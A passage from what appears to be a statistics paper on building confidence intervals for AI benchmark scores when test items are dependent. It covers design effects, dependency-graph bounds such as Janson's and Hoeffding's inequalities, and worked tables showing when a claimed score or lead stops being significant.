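In the running example, $k$ is 19. Multiplying the naive standard error of 1.45 points by $\sqrt{20}$ gives a standard error of 6.5 points and an interval of plus or minus 12.7 points. This interval covers the target more than 99.9% of the time because the true design effect is 6.7, not 20. It is also shorter than the mean-type interval of 15.9 points and doesn't change from one analyst to the next.

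Aronow, Crawford and Zubizarreta (2016), in *Confidence intervals for means under constrained dependence*, show that the average number of dependent partners per item is enough to bound $D$ if all items have the same variance. This helps when a few sources are much larger than the rest. In the earlier example of a web scrape with 500 copies of one page among 10,000 items, each copy has 499 partners, so the maximum number of partners only limits $D$ to 500. The average is 25, which limits $D$ to 26, compared with a true value of 13.5.

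Aronow and colleagues analysed a survey of 1,022 people at high risk of HIV in St Petersburg. Participants reported how many contacts they had in the surveyed population, but not who those contacts were. About 33% had HIV, and the naive interval ran from 30% to 36%. Allowing for the reported numbers of contacts gave a wider interval, from 21% to 45%. When items may have different variances, the researchers instead search for the pattern of links that gives the largest variance estimate and is consistent with everyone's number of contacts. In the survey, this gave a slightly shorter interval, from 22% to 44%. For scores of 0 and 1 with the same limit $k$ for every item, the two calculations give practically the same result.

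These intervals still assume that the average is close to normal. An inequality that Svante Janson published in 2004 removes this assumption. For scores between 0 and 1 with a dependency graph of maximum degree $k$, it implies

$$P\big(|\bar s-\mu|\ge\varepsilon\big) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2n\varepsilon^2}{1+k}\right).$$

The factor $1+k$ comes from sorting the items one by one into $1+k$ sets, placing each item in a set that contains none of its neighbours. Such a set always exists because an item has at most $k$ neighbours. The items within each set are independent, so Wassily Hoeffding's 1963 inequality bounds the error of the set's total. The sets may depend on each other in any way, and allowing for this divides the exponent by $1+k$.

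Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives the 95% interval

$$\bar s \pm \sqrt{\frac{(1+k)\ln 40}{2n}},$$

which is plus or minus 19.2 points in the running example. Fifty independent scores would give the same width. The interval is wider than the 12.7 points from the variance limit because it holds for any number of items and any distribution of scores between 0 and 1.

| Limit $k$ | Variance limit, half-width (points) | Janson's inequality, half-width (points) |
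|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 9.6 |
| 19 | 12.7 | 19.2 |
| 49 | 20.1 | 30.4 |

If the evaluator can also bound the correlation between related items by $\rho$, the design effect is at most $1+k\rho$. With $k = 19$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the interval shrinks from 12.7 to 9.2 points. Correlations measured on similar benchmarks could support such a bound, although they range from 0.10 for RACE-H to 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic.

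Both limits require items outside an item's neighbourhood to be independent of it. A common shock, such as the prompt format, makes every item depend on every other, so $k$ is $n-1$ and the interval is too wide to be useful.

### The design effect at which a claim fails

An evaluator who can't defend any particular value of $k$ or $D$ can report how large the design effect would have to be to overturn a claim. If the claim is that the true score lies above some value $c$, the 95% interval excludes $c$ as long as $D$ is below

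$$D^* = \left(\frac{\bar s-c}{1.96\,\mathrm{SE}_{\text{naive}}}\right)^2.$$

The table applies this to a score of 70% on 1,000 items. The third column gives the largest number of partners each item could have with the claim still certain to hold. The last column gives the intraclass correlation at which the claim would fail if the items came in groups of 20.

| Claim | $D^*$ | Safe number of partners | Failing correlation, groups of 20 |
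|---|---|---|---|
| Above 65% | 3.1 | 2 | 0.11 |
| Above 60% | 12.4 | 11 | 0.60 |
| Above 50% | 50 | 48 | None |

The first claim is fragile because many of the benchmarks with measured design effects have values above 3.1. The third claim holds even if a model gets the 20 items in each group either all right or all wrong.

The design effect can also account for common shocks. A prompt-format effect of 3 points adds 4.3 to the design effect of a 1,000-item benchmark, which would overturn the first claim even if the items were otherwise independent.

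To compare two systems, the evaluator uses the difference between their scores and its paired standard error. In the earlier example, A led B by 5 points and the naive paired interval was plus or minus 2.9 points, so $D^*$ is 3.0. A's lead would still be significant under Kotawala's median design effect for neighbouring systems on MMLU-Pro, 1.88, but not under either of the two largest.
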